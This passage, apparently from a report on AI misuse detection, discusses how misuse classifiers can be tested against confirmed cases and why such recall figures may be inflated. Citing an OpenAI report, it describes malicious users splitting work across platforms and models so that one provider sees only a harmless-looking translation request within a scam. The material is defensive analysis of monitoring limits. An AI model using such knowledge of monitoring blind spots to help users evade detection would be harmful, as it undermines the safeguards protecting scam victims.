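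A company could use the confirmed cases to test its classifiers by measuring how many of the harmful conversations they flag. The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse that investigators already know how to find, and it would probably be too high if the same classifiers had helped investigators find the cases.

One company's logs may not show a whole malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users seldom limit themselves to one platform and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of their work. A company that sees only a request to translate a message can correctly classify the task as translation and have no sign that the message is part of a scam.
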